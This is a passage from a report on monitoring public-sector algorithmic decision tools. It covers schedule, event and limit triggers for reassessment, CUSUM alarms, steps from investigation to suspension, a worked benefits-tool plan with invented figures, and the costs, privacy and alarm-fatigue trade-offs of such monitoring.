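The authority and the IT University of Copenhagen worked on the framework for six years, according to a later account, *X-RAI* (2024). *The Danish Business Authority’s Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) draws lessons for other organisations from the authority's strategies. All of these accounts come from researchers who worked with the authority, so they are better evidence that a public body can keep up such a routine than that the routine catches most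 problems.

### Schedules, events and limits

A plan can require a reassessment on a fixed date, after a particular event, or when a measurement passes a limit. Each kind of trigger misses something:

| Trigger | Examples | What it is good at catching | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A check every quarter, a full revalidation every year | Slow drift that nobody caused deliberately | Faults that come and go between checks |
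| Event | A new version, threshold, population or law | Changes that staff know about | Silent updates and gradual changes in habits |
| Limit | A CUSUM alarm, a cap on a group's false positive rate | Measured changes, whatever their cause | Harms that nobody measures, and changes in very small groups |

The laws described earlier mostly require checks on a schedule or after certain events. They would work better if they also set limits that require action when crossed, because a schedule obliges an agency to look at results such as PATTERN's growing racial gap, but not to do anything about them.

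A reassessment triggered by a planned change is most useful before the change takes effect. If staff plan to raise a threshold or extend a tool to new applicants, they can first run the changed version on saved cases, much as an agency can run a fixed set of prompts before accepting a new language model. After the change, they should start a new baseline but keep the old one. Otherwise, a tool could pass every comparison with the previous version while small deteriorations add up to a large departure from the version the agency approved.

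A monitoring plan could treat credible outside evidence as a trigger for reassessment, with a deadline of a few weeks for the agency running the system to do its own check. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that a Swedish model for detecting benefit fraud was flagging some groups disproportionately. The data protection authority became involved in June 2025, seven months after the report, and the social insurance agency later stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

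### From investigation to suspension

An alarm shows only that something may have changed, so it should not always lead the agency to switch off the tool. The agency should first check for routine explanations, such as a broken data feed or a batch of late outcomes. If the change is real, the agency can restrict the tool, for example by having a second officer approve each flag, while it looks for the cause. It should suspend the tool if there is serious harm or a problem it cannot explain or contain.

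*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three layers. Frontline staff correct individual outputs, developers watch results across many cases and recalibrate or retrain the model, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who corrects one report cannot tell from it that the tool has become worse for women, so people in each layer need a way to pass on what they find. Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. OpenAI's testers were in that situation in April 2025.

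A quick technical correction can widen the gap between groups. Narla tested a common correction, a separate threshold for each group, on models for lending, healthcare, criminal justice and other fields. It reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5. Four cases are very few, but they are a reason not to adjust a tool automatically whenever a small gap appears.

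Suspending a tool also has drawbacks, because whatever replaces it may be no fairer. An agency should measure its fallback in the same way as the tool before launch, and keep enough trained staff to run it. Without a workable alternative, officials may find reasons to ignore an alarm.

The plan should also cover what happens while people disagree about the evidence. The British face search case suggests keeping the safer setting in place until an independent reviewer agrees to lift it.

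### An illustrative plan for a benefits tool

The following example plan uses invented figures. A council receives 2,000 benefit applications a month, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B. A tool flags some of them for investigation, which takes three months. In both groups, 10% of applications contain a serious error. The tool flags 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it flags 16% of applications in each group.

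Before launch, the council promises that honest applicants in both groups will face the same risk of investigation, and that this risk will never exceed 15% in either group. It wants to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between the groups.

| What staff check | How often | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, zeros and the mix of applicants | Weekly | A sudden change that nobody can explain |
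| Share of each group flagged | Monthly | A CUSUM alarm |
| Overrides and complaints, by office and group | Monthly | A clear trend, or a request from frontline staff |
| False positive rate in each group | Monthly, as investigations finish | A CUSUM alarm with k = 1.5 points and h = 3 |
| A random 100 unflagged applications, half from each group | Monthly, with results combined each year | A clear difference in missed cases |
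| Full revalidation by someone who did not build the tool | Yearly, and before any new version, threshold or type of applicant | Failure to meet the launch standards |

The responses are also fixed in advance:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Any alarm | The council investigates within two weeks and records the explanation |
| A confirmed difference of 3 points or more | A second officer must approve every flag until the council has corrected the problem |
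| A false positive rate above 15% in either group over three months | The council suspends the tool, and caseworkers screen applications until the independent reviewer approves its return |

Suppose the false positive rate in group B rises to 13% in January. The first results arrive in April because investigations take three months, and the CUSUM needs about three months of data on average, so the alarm goes off around the end of June. By then, about 65 more honest people in group B will have faced an investigation than if the rate had stayed at 10%.

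If the council thinks 65 is too many, it can finish investigations faster, or lower h and accept more false alarms. The share of group B flagged also rises from 16% to 18.7% straight away, which gives the council an earlier clue. That rise alone could justify a quick look at a sample of flagged cases, but it wouldn't show that the new flags are wrong.

The 15% cap is unlikely to cause a suspension by chance. If the true rate in group B were 12%, the probability of a three-month figure above 15% would be about 0.1%.

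The council can measure wrong flags far better than missed cases. Only about 4% of unflagged applications contain a serious error, so treating them all as correct would lower the estimated false positive rate only from 10% to 9.7%. But 600 random checks in each group over a year would find only about 21 missed cases per group. The council would then know only that the tool's sensitivity in group B was between about 62% and 80%. If sensitivity had fallen to 50% in one group, the yearly comparison would have less than an even chance of detecting the drop.

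That weakness may be acceptable in a tool whose main harm is a groundless investigation. A cancer screening tool would require the opposite of the council's priorities, with most of the effort going into finding missed cases, because a missed case can be fatal.

### Cost, missing data, privacy and alarm fatigue

The random checks would be expensive. The tool flags about 320 applications a month, so 100 extra checks would add almost a third to the caseload, and about 96 of those 100 applicants would have done nothing wrong. The council could reduce the burden by checking documents it already holds instead of summoning applicants. It could also do fewer checks and accept that it will know less about missed cases. Participants in the NIST workshops saw two ways forward: cheaper monitoring, or organisations willing to pay more for it. A tool that sorts incoming mail doesn't need a plan like this,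 but if a council can't afford to find out whether a tool is flagging the wrong people, it should consider that when deciding whether to use the tool at all.

Many agencies do not record ethnicity, disability or other characteristics that they would need for these comparisons. They can ask people to volunteer the information, or have a statistics office link it in a secure setting. Some may be tempted to guess a person's group from a name or postcode, but mistakes in the guesses make a gap look smaller. If 80% of the people in each guessed group truly belong to it, and the mistakes are otherwise random, then

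measured gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × true gap

A true gap of 5 points would look like 3, and the agency would need almost three times as many cases to detect it. When the agency has guessed which group each person belongs to, a small measured gap is weak evidence that the true gap is small. In practice the wrong guesses may not be random, and the measured gap could then be larger or smaller than the true one.

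Collecting more data also puts privacy at risk. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations cannot legally share without consent, and that times and details can identify someone even without a name. An agency can limit this risk by keeping people's characteristics separate from case files and giving analysts only totals. But totals can hide combinations of groups, as they did in Amsterdam, so the agency should choose the important combinations before it discards the detail.

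Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them. An agency that tracks four measures in each of eight groups monitors 32 series. Even if each series produces a false alarm only once every five years, staff will face more than six false alarms a year. If half of the real problems are also minor, staff may reasonably start to dismiss every alarm.

The council's plan avoids some of this by tying its strictest responses to one measure, the false positive rate, and using the others mainly to look for causes. But focusing on one measure is also risky. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this risk as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. Investigators who know that a high false positive rate will get the tool suspended could start recording trivial errors as serious ones, and the rate would fall without benefiting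 applicants. The yearly reviewer should therefore re-examine a sample of the investigators' findings as well as the tool's scores.
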